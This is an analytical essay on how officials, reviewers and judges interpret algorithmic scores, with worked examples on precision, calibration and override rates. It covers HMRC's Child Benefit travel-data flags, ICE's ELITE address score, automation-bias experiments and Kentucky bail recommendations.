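- By the end of December, HMRC had resumed payments to 17,048 of the 23,794. Its permanent secretary, John-Paul Marks, gave this to MPs as 71%, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. The Guardian's figures had just over 1,100 parents confirmed as ineligible and more than 5,500 cases unresolved.
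- By April 2026, HMRC had confirmed 59% as eligible, which is about 14,000 people, according to the National Audit Office.

The figure of 17,000 counts people whose payments had resumed, not all of whom were necessarily entitled to them, because HMRC had restarted some payments automatically once it realised that something was wrong. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) gives the later share confirmed as ineligible as 38%. That would be about 9,000 people, more than December's ineligible and unresolved cases combined. If both counts cover the same claims, some of the parents whose payments resumed in the autumn were later found to be ineligible.

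The best estimate of the precision is therefore 38%, far better than the 14% in the worked example and better than the 21% of DWP's reviews that found an error. Using the figure of just over 1,100 would have given a precision of about 5%. Precision can be measured only after the cases are settled, and restarting a payment doesn't necessarily mean that someone checked the case and found the flag was wrong.

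HMRC's flags had respectable precision, but it got into trouble because it acted before checking them. In the pilot, it checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE) records early on, which show the tax that employers deduct from wages. A parent on a British payroll every month probably hasn't emigrated, so these records, which HMRC already held, were independent evidence for updating the odds above. HMRC dropped this check for the rollout, and the National Audit Office blames its removal for "much higher levels" of eligible claimants having their payments suspended.

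The missing check was particularly important because the errors were not spread evenly. A missing return flight might be decent evidence that a parent in Birmingham has emigrated, but it is almost no evidence for a parent in Belfast who usually flies home via Dublin. An average precision would hide this difference, much as overall calibration hid the difference between defendants with and without an address.

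The OECD's incident database entry *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025) classifies the affair as an AI incident and describes the analysis as "likely involving AI or algorithmic decision-making". According to the National Audit Office, HMRC matched two sets of records, and no model learned from past cases or estimated anybody's probability of fraud. Base rates still matter, since any flag can be right or wrong. In one way a match is harder to question than a score of 38%, because the score looks uncertain, while "No return journey found" reads like a fact and may be true. The doubtful step is inferring from the missing record that the parent lives abroad, and nobody had estimated how likely that inference was to be right.

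HMRC reintroduced the PAYE check in the autumn. When it relaunched the scheme in March 2026, it also gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it suspended payments. The extra month makes a wrong flag much less harmful, though it does not improve the precision.

HMRC calculates that the first rollout saved £60 million, and it expects to save £366 million over five years. The National Audit Office thinks HMRC should keep trying such methods but manage the risks better. That seems fair, although there is little information about how parents were affected. By April 2026 HMRC had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation, or about £63 each.

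### ELITE: a score for an address

ICE uses Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE), a tool from the American data-analysis company Palantir. According to 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, it puts potential deportation targets on a map, brings up a dossier on each one and shows a "confidence score" for the person's current address. This score is easy to mistake for a judgement about the person. It is out of 100, according to the user guide cited in The New Republic's *ICE Is Using a Terrifying Palantir App to Determine Where to Raid*.

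A score of 90 is therefore about where somebody lives. It is not evidence that the person is in the country unlawfully, or that an officer may arrest them. Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, describes the number more broadly, as a score for "how accurate the information on a target is". An officer who understood it that way might think a 90 also meant that the immigration history in the dossier was accurate. Many officers are new to the job, because ICE added more than 12,000 employees in a rapid hiring drive. One of them told Loftus that ELITE is among the first applications a new officer receives.

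The underlying data make the confusion more serious. Some of the addresses come from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. These addresses may well be current, since people want their insurer to be able to reach them. But Bove (2026) reports in *Palantir/ICE connections draw fire as questions raised about tool tracking Medicaid data* that KFF, a health policy research organisation, doubts that anyone could use this type of data to identify immigrants who are not lawfully present.

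A person's appearance on ELITE's map does not establish their immigration status. In a lawsuit over arrests in Oregon, an officer testified that ELITE maps people with an "immigration nexus". Testimony established that this could mean little more than earlier contact with the immigration authorities, and that it could include people who had immigrated lawfully and become citizens. *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*, published by Biometric Update, reports these details from the judge's opinion.

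As a hypothetical example, suppose that a score of 90 means a 90% chance that the person lives at the address, and that half of the people on the map are in the country unlawfully. If the two facts are independent, an officer has a 45% chance (0.9 × 0.5) of finding that a particular target lives there and is unlawfully present. Better address data could raise this to 50% at most, because even a perfect address score contains no information about immigration status.

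An address score doesn't help an immigration officer meet either legal requirement for an arrest without a warrant. The officer needs reason to believe that the person is violating immigration law and is likely to escape before a warrant can be obtained, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the Oregon case *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.

### From one address to a neighbourhood

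An ICE officer said in a deposition, quoted in The New Republic, that he and his colleagues preferred denser areas to a house with a single pin on the map where "the likelihood of them actually living there is like 10 percent". This is a sensible way to save time, but it means that officers are using an estimate of whether someone lives at an address to decide where to go.

Suppose an apartment complex has 20 pins, each with a 10% chance of being current. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the 20 people lives there is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The officers can be fairly confident that they have come to the right place, but they have learned almost nothing about the man walking out of the front door, who may not be any of the 20.

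An ICE operation in Woodburn, Oregon, in October 2025 shows how the gaps can add up. A team went to an apartment complex that one officer had called "target rich". The officers saw a man get into a white van, checked the number plate and found that the registered owner was on a target list. They followed the van without confirming who was driving it. During the arrests, an officer photographed a woman and searched for her face in the face-recognition app Mobile Fortify. The app returned a "similar person", and the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not". A second search returned somebody else. At each stage, the officers had some evidence about one fact (a place, a vehicle's owner, a face) but needed to know another.

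The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, describes ELITE much more modestly. According to its inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, the tool outputs only "normalized address data", which officers review and validate before deciding what to do. DHS concluded that ELITE was not a "high-impact" system, a category that would have brought stricter safeguards.

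DHS is right about what the score measures, but its account of how officers use the tool is less convincing. The user guide calls ELITE a "targeting tool", and the testimony shows officers using it to choose where to go. The promise of human review also omits what the reviewer is supposed to check. An officer could carefully confirm an address from three separate sources without ever asking whether the person who lives there is deportable.

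The accuracy of the address score is itself unclear. Testimony in the Oregon case described ELITE's leads as, "generally speaking", "not accurate". This is a general impression from the field, and leads can be wrong for reasons other than the address, but there are no published figures to check it against. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) notes that the public record lacks information about the system's accuracy, its human-review safeguards and the training that agents receive. Without accuracy figures, nobody outside the agency can say whether nine out of ten addresses scored 90 are current.

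In February 2026 the judge, Mustafa Kasubhai, ordered ICE to stop making warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon unless the arresting agent had first assessed whether the person was likely to escape. The government appealed in April. The order is preliminary, and it is based on the missing assessments, not on a finding that ELITE is unlawful. Under the order, an officer who sees a score of 90 still has to assess whether the person is likely to escape before making a warrantless arrest.

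### When a language model states its own confidence

The addresses that ELITE scores are another source of uncertainty. According to the inventory entry, large language models extract them from criminal records such as rap sheets and warrants. A model might correctly copy an address from a warrant that is six years out of date. High confidence that the address was copied correctly would be justified, but an officer who mistook it for confidence that the person still lives there would go to the wrong house.

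Language models can also state their confidence in ordinary sentences, as in "I am 95% sure that the claimant lived alone". The model generates the "95%" in the same way as the rest of the sentence, although it looks like the output of a calculation. The number may or may not rise and fall with the model's real chance of being right, and the only way to find out is to test it like any other score.

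If a model processes 1,000 documents and gives 95% confidence each time, but staff who check the originals find 850 correct answers, the model is overconfident by ten percentage points. A reviewer who knows this can read "95%" as 85%. A worse problem is that she can't use the scores to find the 150 wrong answers, because every answer has the same score. The software that scored every benefit claim at 2% had the same defect, and correcting the average doesn't fix it.

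The result of a calibration test also applies only to the task tested. A model that is well calibrated on typed forms may be badly overconfident about handwritten ones, and good calibration on exam questions is weak evidence that a model's confidence will be reliable when an official needs to know whether two people live together as a couple. Calibration is hard to test on such gray-area judgements because there may be no agreed right answer.

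Officials may interpret a confidence level differently when it is expressed in words. One may take "likely" to mean 60% and another 90%, and both can defend their reading. An agency could collect every case in which a model wrote "likely" and publish how often it was right, but officials would have to know that figure and remember it while reading. As far as the court record shows, the officer who received a "similar person" result from Mobile Fortify had no such figure.

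A single word such as "probably" can also cover several claims. The sentence "The claimant probably moved in with her partner in March and knew that she had to report it" contains claims about where she lived, when she moved and what she knew. If each has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A tenancy agreement might support the first two. The third separates fraud from a mistake, and the model may have had no evidence for it.

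When a reviewer in doubt asks the model whether it is sure, the answer may be useful if it leads her to a document she had missed. Otherwise, the answer comes from the same system and the same file, so she shouldn't count it as a second piece of evidence, whereas a payroll record would have given HMRC one.

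## Experiments on when people follow wrong scores

A reviewer may understand what a score means and still follow it when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output and neglect evidence against it, can lead to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice. For example, an official might stop a payment because of a fraud flag even though a bank statement in the file clears the claimant. An error of omission is missing a problem that the system did not flag, such as when the official accepts a forged tenancy agreement because the claim had a low score.

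The research began in aviation, and later authors still cite Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) for the idea. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises early work on aviation and system monitoring in which people made both errors while using systems that involved no AI.

People also make the opposite mistake, rejecting automated advice that is better than their own judgement. This tendency is called algorithm aversion. Barot describes forecasting experiments from 2015 by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people chose between an algorithm's predictions and a human's, such as how successful a song would be. After seeing the algorithm make mistakes, they tended to choose the human, whose error rate was up to twice as high.

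A third pattern is selective adherence, or following automated advice mainly when it fits what one already believes. A police officer who thinks young men are dangerous might accept every high score for a young man but question every one for an older woman. The rate at which he overrides the software could still look normal to his supervisor.

### Why the override rate isn't enough

Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, d the correct-override rate and f the wrong-override rate. Assume that every output is simply right or wrong, so that overriding a wrong one always produces the right decision. Then:

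share of outputs overridden = pd + (1 − p)f

share of final decisions that are wrong = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

Suppose that 10% of outputs are wrong in each of two offices, and that reviewers in both override 5% of everything they see.

| | d | f | Overrides per 1,000 cases | Final errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | – | – | 0 | 100 |
| First office | 50% | 0% | 50 | 50 |
| Second office | 5% | 5% | 50 | 140 |

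The two offices have the same override rate. Reviewers in the first override half of the wrong outputs and none of the right ones. Reviewers in the second do no better than if they chose outputs to override at random. They correct five wrong outputs and make 45 right ones wrong, so their office would make fewer mistakes without the review.

Review reduces errors only if pd is greater than (1 − p)f, so d/f must be greater than (1 − p)/p. The more accurate the software is, the better a reviewer has to be to improve on it. When 10% of outputs are wrong, reviewers must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one, and when 1% are wrong, more than 99 times as likely. In the benefits office imagined earlier, 86% of the flags were wrong, so almost any reviewer would have helped.

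A good experiment therefore has to include both right and wrong outputs and report d and f separately. It also has to establish what people would have decided without advice, because someone who agrees with a wrong score may have made the same mistake on their own. Few experiments do all of this.

### Checking figures from company reports

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured both rates. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a suggested figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions, and decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers told participants that the suggestions came from an AI, but had prepared them by hand to control the mistakes. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four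 of their suggested figures were wrong.

Participants judged about two-thirds of the seven suggestions correctly, only modestly better than the 57% (four of seven) they would have scored by rejecting them all.

How often participants caught a mistake depended on what kind it was. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules on what counted as a valid figure, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. One correct suggestion took some knowledge of how companies account for purchased electricity to understand, and 79% of participants wrongly rejected it. Participants didn't slow down for wrong suggestions, spending an average of 54 seconds on those screens and 55 on the others.

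This probably matters for officials too. A benefits officer who can spot a wrong date of birth in seconds may miss that a model has wrongly classified two flatmates as a couple, because she has to know the rule and apply it to see the mistake.

Beck and colleagues found that a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. It also did not matter whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong.

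Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions and so missed more errors, which Bengio and colleagues accurately cite as evidence that people correct less when correcting takes effort. But these participants also rejected fewer *correct* suggestions, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66% for the others. The difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues controlled for other factors, so the extra work appears to have had little effect on accuracy.

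### Why sceptics did well

Participants' attitude to AI, which 1,230 of them had described in a survey a week earlier, was the strongest predictor of their performance. Sceptics missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. This result alone does not show that agencies should hire sceptics as reviewers.

However, this advantage may depend on how many of the suggestions were wrong. Sceptics also rejected more correct suggestions, which causes few errors when most suggestions are wrong but many when most are correct. In a hypothetical example, a trusting reviewer overrides 60% of wrong suggestions and 10% of correct ones, while a sceptical reviewer overrides 80% and 30%.

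| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors with no review | Errors after trusting reviewer | Errors after sceptical reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57%, as in the experiment | 57% | 27% | 24% |
| 10% | 10% | 13% | 29% |

The sceptical reviewer does slightly better than the trusting one in the first row but very badly in the second, where even the trusting reviewer makes things worse. An agency can't tell which reviewer to prefer unless it knows how often its own software is wrong.

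The experiment also had no comparison group working without suggestions, as Beck and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the people who accepted a figure that broke the rules would presumably have chosen a wrong figure on their own. Their errors show that the review failed, but not that the suggestion caused the failure.

### Experts with and without advice

Jacobs and colleagues (2021) did have a comparison group, according to Barot. They asked clinicians to choose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients, either on their own or with a machine-learning system's recommendation and a short justification. Overall, the clinicians did about equally well with and without the system, and in both cases worse than the system alone. But when the recommendation was wrong, as judged by a panel of experts, the clinicians who saw it did worse than those who did not. Since overall performance was about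 the same, the right recommendations must have helped roughly as much as the wrong ones hurt.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. At least two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate on the screen. Their accuracy improved overall, but the researchers also found a 7% rate of experts switching from a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice, close to the 6% to 11% that an earlier review had found in other medical fields.

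This is a strict measure of automation bias because it counts only people who had shown they could get the answer right. It leaves out anyone who started wrong and stayed wrong because the AI agreed with them. The sample was small (28 people), so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

The experts had a time limit for half of the images. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, because the experts relied more on the AI's number. More experienced experts relied on it less.

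A risk score is a number, so reviewers can also follow it partway. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a probation officer thinks a man has a 20% chance of reoffending, sees a score of 60% and settles on 40%, the weight she gave the score is (40 − 20) / (60 − 20), or 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the score, and 1 would mean she adopted it. Rosbach and colleagues report that people move about 30% of the way towards advice on average. In their own statistical model, the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's first estimate.

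Giving a score a high weight can be reasonable. If the officer and the score are about equally accurate and make independent errors, it is sensible for her to average her own estimate with the score. If the score is much more accurate, she should move closer to it. Participants in Green and colleagues' reoffending experiment would on average have done better to copy the algorithm, but they couldn't tell that this was the case.

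### Would people follow a colleague just as readily?

Someone who accepts a wrong score from a computer might have accepted the same score from a colleague. Researchers can test this by giving people identical advice labelled as coming from either a computer or a person.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people gave advice more weight when they believed that an algorithm had produced it. This doesn't necessarily contradict the work on algorithm aversion. Dietvorst's participants turned against the algorithm after watching it fail, and people who have never seen one fail may well start out trusting it.

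Professionals may say they distrust a machine and still follow its advice. Barot describes a 2021 experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave doctors diagnostic advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human, although humans had written all of it. The more expert doctors rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but bad advice made diagnoses worse under either label. An agency would miss this effect if it only asked its staff whether they trusted the software.

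In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, told them that either a human or an AI had set it, and asked them to revise it. When the original score was too harsh, the gap between the revised score and an objective rating was 22% larger if the experts had been told that an AI set the original than if they had been told a human did. When the original score was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

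Part of the explanation seems to be that experts thought the AI was more capable when it was harsh. This is worrying for risk scores, where a harsh error means rating a harmless person as dangerous. But marking an essay is very different from deciding whether to release a defendant. Every score in the experiment was also wrong, so it can't show whether the AI label also discouraged experts from changing accurate scores.

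The three studies in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) came closest to the situation of a public official. Each had between 605 and 1,345 participants. In the first, participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert of how well a teacher would perform, together with other evidence that contradicted it. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the study found no automation bias in this sense.

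The second study varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human. The algorithm therefore doesn't seem to have caused this selective adherence. But the finding undermines the hope that a neutral score will produce neutral decisions, because people can choose when to follow it. Barot reports that Green and colleagues found something similar, in that participants' bias against certain types of defendant amplified the algorithm's own bias.

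The third study, the largest, tested civil servants instead of the ordinary citizens in the first two. It again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which had broken shortly before, had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the study can't confirm it, because civil servants may differ from ordinary citizens in other ways. If the explanation is right, it is unclear how long the effect lasts.

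### West Point and the 45% figure

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants saw an aircraft and had a few seconds to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Kahn and colleagues looked for errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide.

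The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, while both groups "rejected" correct advice in about 45%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. If so, human reviewers would be more likely to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice, which is nearly the opposite of the usual worry.

The 45% probably doesn't mean this, because participants counted as rejecting correct advice whenever they didn't switch answers, apparently even when they had no reason to. Members of the public completed 7,020 trials. An AI gave the advice in 45% of them, and half of all trials were easy, which makes about 1,580 easy trials with AI advice. The published comparison covers 1,592, so it appears to include all of these trials, not just those in which the AI contradicted the participant. If so, a participant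 who correctly called an aircraft friendly, saw that the AI agreed and kept her answer was counted as averse to algorithms.

The 9.0% and 3.9% need adjusting too, because they are shares of all easy trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, both rates roughly doubled, to 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

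Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain the difference, but the groups also differed in basic skill. In the practice rounds, the public identified 52% of the aircraft correctly, close to chance, while the cadets identified 77%. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after a statistical adjustment that included practice scores, which supports the training explanation, although five practice aircraft give only a rough measure of ability. The surveys also took place three years apart, in 2022 and 2025, and many people became more familiar with AI in between.

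By design, the advice was right only about half the time. With two possible answers, that is about as good as guessing, so a participant who ignored all of it would have lost nothing on average. It is hard to call ignoring such advice an irrational aversion to algorithms.

### What a confidence label changes

Many systems display a confidence level with each output, which could in principle help reviewers decide which outputs to check more closely. To test whether it does, an experimenter has to keep the output the same, change only the stated confidence, and measure how often people agree with the output, how often they are right, and how sure they feel.

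How often reviewers agree with a system is a poor measure of how accurate their decisions are. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. It marks 800 as "high confidence", of which 40 are wrong, and 200 as "low confidence", of which 60 are wrong. One reviewer ignores these labels, corrects half of the wrong outputs and makes 5% of the right ones wrong. That leaves 95 errors, only five fewer than with no review.

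Her colleague uses the labels. He examines the low-confidence outputs closely, correcting 80% of the wrong ones and wrongly changing 15% of the right ones. He only glances at the high-confidence outputs, correcting 30% of the wrong ones and wrongly changing 1% of the right ones. He ends up with about 69 errors, even though he overrides the system about as often as she does (89 times, compared with her 95).

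The gain depends entirely on the labels being informative. If 10% of the outputs were wrong in both groups, the same habits would leave him with about 94 errors, and the labels would not have helped. Even with good labels, he lets through 28 of the 40 high-confidence errors, compared with her 20, so the people affected by those errors are worse off with him.

The West Point experiment used words to vary confidence, describing the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or as still undergoing it. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials after the first description and 4.6% after the second. For the public, the figures were almost identical, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets are better than the public at matching their trust to a system's quality.

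The cadets paid attention to the description, but it was unrelated to how often the advice was right, so responding to it couldn't have made them more accurate. Outside the experiment, a well-tested system usually is better, so their reaction would be reasonable, though it would also make them easier to mislead if a vendor exaggerated its testing. The result doesn't show how they would have reacted to a figure, such as 90% instead of 60%.

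A reviewer's confidence may be of limited use for catching errors. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathology experts who were more confident when working alone relied less on the AI, while those who were more confident when using the AI relied on it more. They did not vary confidence experimentally, so they can't show whether confidence affected reliance or the reverse. People may feel surer when a second source agrees with them, even if they moved towards its answer to reach that agreement. In that case, asking a reviewer how sure she is after she has seen the score would partly measure the score's influence on her.

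### Why the results disagree

Some of these experiments found that people follow machines too readily, some found that they don't, and some found both. Part of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether people follow an algorithm more than a human, while Rosbach and colleagues asked whether wrong advice from an AI makes experts abandon right answers. People could easily abandon right answers because of an AI's advice even if they would follow a human's just as readily. This distinction makes little difference to a claimant who loses her benefits, but it matters to an agency looking for a remedy, because replacing the software with a human adviser might not help.

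Studies also differ in whom they test. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine had used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online jobs, on tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Seven studies tested experts on work that resembled their own. Four of those found no automation bias, and three found it but with much weaker evidence.

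Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in earlier studies came from participants who had no incentive to review the advice properly. Online workers earn more per hour if they finish quickly, which they can do by accepting every suggestion. A social worker who has to visit the family next week has more reason to check the advice.

This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. The survey's breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten, so the exact counts are uncertain. Counting studies also gives small ones as much weight as large ones, even though a small study can miss a bias because of its size. The experts differed from the online workers in both knowledge and motivation, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Beck and colleagues tried to change motivation alone by offering a bonus, which had no clear effect, but £0.75 for the top tenth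 of participants is a weak incentive.

The task also affects how much people rely on a machine. Most of the studies that found automation bias asked people to predict the future, which Ziadeh and Knoche think encourages reliance because it is harder than judging the present. Risk scores are often used for such predictions, so officials may have a professional's motivation and still face the type of question on which people rely most on a machine.

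Experience may do less to protect officials from following wrong scores than it does for doctors. A pathologist can often learn later whether a diagnosis was right, but an official who intervenes usually can't find out whether the score was right. Twenty years in the job may therefore make an official more confident without making her much better at spotting a wrong score.

### From the laboratory to the office

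Some findings should carry over to officials reasonably well. Wrong advice can make trained professionals do worse than they would have done alone, even when advice helps them on average. People find errors more easily when they can check the advice against something on the page. Nobody can tell from an override rate alone whether a review is working. This last finding follows from the arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on who took part.

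The 7% from pathology and the 18.2% from the aircraft task can't be used to estimate how often a benefits officer follows a wrong fraud flag. In the experiments by Beck and Kahn, about half of the advice was wrong, which gave attentive participants many chances to become suspicious. An official may see hundreds of correct outputs before a wrong one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. In this respect, the experiments may underestimate how often officials follow wrong outputs from accurate software.

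They may overestimate it in other respects, because officials know their field and answer for their decisions. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

Experiments are also short. Participants in the emissions study judged ten tables, typically in under a minute each, whereas an official may use the same system for years. Bengio and colleagues mention a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after they began using it. If something similar happens in a benefits office, the correct-override rate could fall without any change in software or staff, and a test in the first week would miss the decline.

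Errors of omission are harder to study, and several of these experiments didn't measure them. At West Point, participants who received no advice had no opportunity to revise their answer. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment with clinicians in which withholding some of an AI's predictions reduced the harm from bad advice but led to more missed cases. An experiment that gives every participant a file also can't reproduce a selection system, in which reviewers never see some files.

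The biggest difference is that these experiments had a right answer, or at least one that a panel of experts had agreed on. Without one, a researcher cannot calculate d or f. For judgements with no clear right answer, such as whether a man's jealousy is "very intense", a researcher could still show the same file to two groups of officers, with a score of 20 for one group and 80 for the other, and measure how much their decisions differed. A large difference would show that the score had influenced them, but not which group had decided correctly.

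## Judges who may override a risk score

Bail decisions seem to offer evidence that laboratory experiments lack, because judges decide what happens to real defendants, and court records later show which of the people they released missed a hearing or were arrested again. Several American studies have used such records, but their results seem to conflict. One found that most judges do worse than a risk tool when they override it, while another found that the tool alone would have done worse than the judge.

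### From an arrest to a bail decision

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes the simple checklist the state used from March 2011 to June 2013. A court employee interviewed each arrested person and answered yes-or-no questions. Most were about criminal history, such as whether the defendant had missed a court date before or had another case pending. Others covered the current charge, the defendant's address and means of support.

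The answers added up to between 0 and 24 points. Up to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. The tool predicted pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or being rearrested before the case ends. Within 24 hours the employee phoned a judge and described the case. The employee could mention the risk level, but not the points behind it. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether to require money bail, a sum the defendant must post to leave jail.

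Until June 2011 the tool gave judges only a prediction. A new state law then added a recommendation that judges not require money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk. A judge could override it by giving the employee a reason, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" was enough.

About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but before the law, judges had waived money bail in only 32% of cases. The legislature recommended leniency for scores below 14, whereas a threshold of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. The predictions would have been the same with either threshold, so the choice reflected how lenient the legislature wanted judges to be.

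### Nobody sees what a detained defendant would have done

When a judge detains a defendant whom a tool recommended releasing, the court can't learn whether he would have missed his hearing or committed a crime if released. It can observe this only when the judge releases the defendant, as in cases where the judge overrides a recommendation to detain. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering it as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. When its loan officers rejected someone whom the software would have accepted, the company couldn't learn whether that person would have repaid the loan.

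Suppose a tool recommends releasing 100 defendants. The judge releases 80, of whom 12 commit misconduct, and detains the other 20. Every override was right if all 20 would have committed misconduct, but she detained 20 people needlessly if none would have. The court's records look the same in both cases, so nobody can use them to calculate how often her overrides were right.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on how favourable the assumptions about the detained defendants were.

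The problem also makes a judge more likely to hear about mistaken releases than mistaken detentions. If she releases someone who then commits a robbery, the error is public, but detaining someone who would have committed no crime harms only that person, who can't prove it was an error.

### Adding a recommendation to an existing score

Because Kentucky calculated its scores the same way before and after June 2011, Albright could isolate the effect of the recommendation. Using about 131,000 cases, she compared low- and moderate-risk defendants, who gained a recommendation, with high-risk defendants, who did not. The share who avoided money bail rose from 31% to about 46% in the first group, with no similar rise in the second.

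That figure probably overstates the effect, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Some judges may therefore have started using the risk level and the recommendation at the same time.

To separate the two, Albright looked at defendants close to the cut-offs. Moving from moderate to low risk changed a defendant's label but not the recommendation. The lower label raised the chance of avoiding money bail by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 points after it. From the ratio of these effects, she estimates that judges were already using the risk levels in about 80% of cases before the law.

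The recommendation also changed at the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Before the law, the share of defendants who avoided money bail was 6.5 percentage points higher just below the cut-off than just above it. After the law, the gap was 12.7 points, an increase of 6.2. Judges using the risk levels for the first time could account for up to 1.6 points of that increase, which leaves 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation. Since 16% of defendants just above the cut-off avoided money bail, the recommendation made leniency 30% to 40% more common in these marginal cases.

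Albright also ran a simpler check on people facing misdemeanour charges who had no risk points. Any judge could tell that they were low-risk, so the label would have added almost no information. The share who avoided money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright suggests that a judge might change her decision without learning anything new about the defendant because, with the recommendation, a mistake would do her less harm. She could point out that the legislature had recommended release. The threshold formula given earlier shows how this could work. Suppose a judge counts a needless detention as 1 unit of harm and a release that goes wrong, including the damage to her own reputation, as 4. She will detain anyone whose risk is above 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. If the recommendation reduces the harm of a bad release to 2, her threshold rises to 1 / (1 + 2), or 33%. She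 now releases a defendant with a 25% risk, although her estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

The court data fit this explanation but don't measure blame. Judges might also have thought they should respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason. In the abstract on her employer's website, Albright uses a broader phrase, "changing the cost of certain decisions", which could cover some of these motives.

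Earlier research on sentencing guidelines makes the basic finding more believable. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which found that miscalculated sentence recommendations, whether too high or too low, still affected the sentences judges imposed. She also cites Hausman's finding that ICE's release rate fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its tool, though ICE changed the tool's predictions at the same time.

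These findings do not show whether Kentucky's judges made better decisions or how many fewer people went to jail. Bail orders can change a lot while the number of people in jail changes little, because some defendants can pay money bail and leave. A 2018 brief from the American Constitution Society concluded that reforms of this type in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations.

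### Most judges against the algorithm

The mid-Atlantic city's tool gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 on the second, which happened in 16% of the 37,855 cases that Angelova and colleagues studied. Judges see the scores and the recommendation in a report that also contains facts the tool doesn't use, such as a detailed description of the charges. They generally decide before the hearing, which usually lasts under five minutes. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

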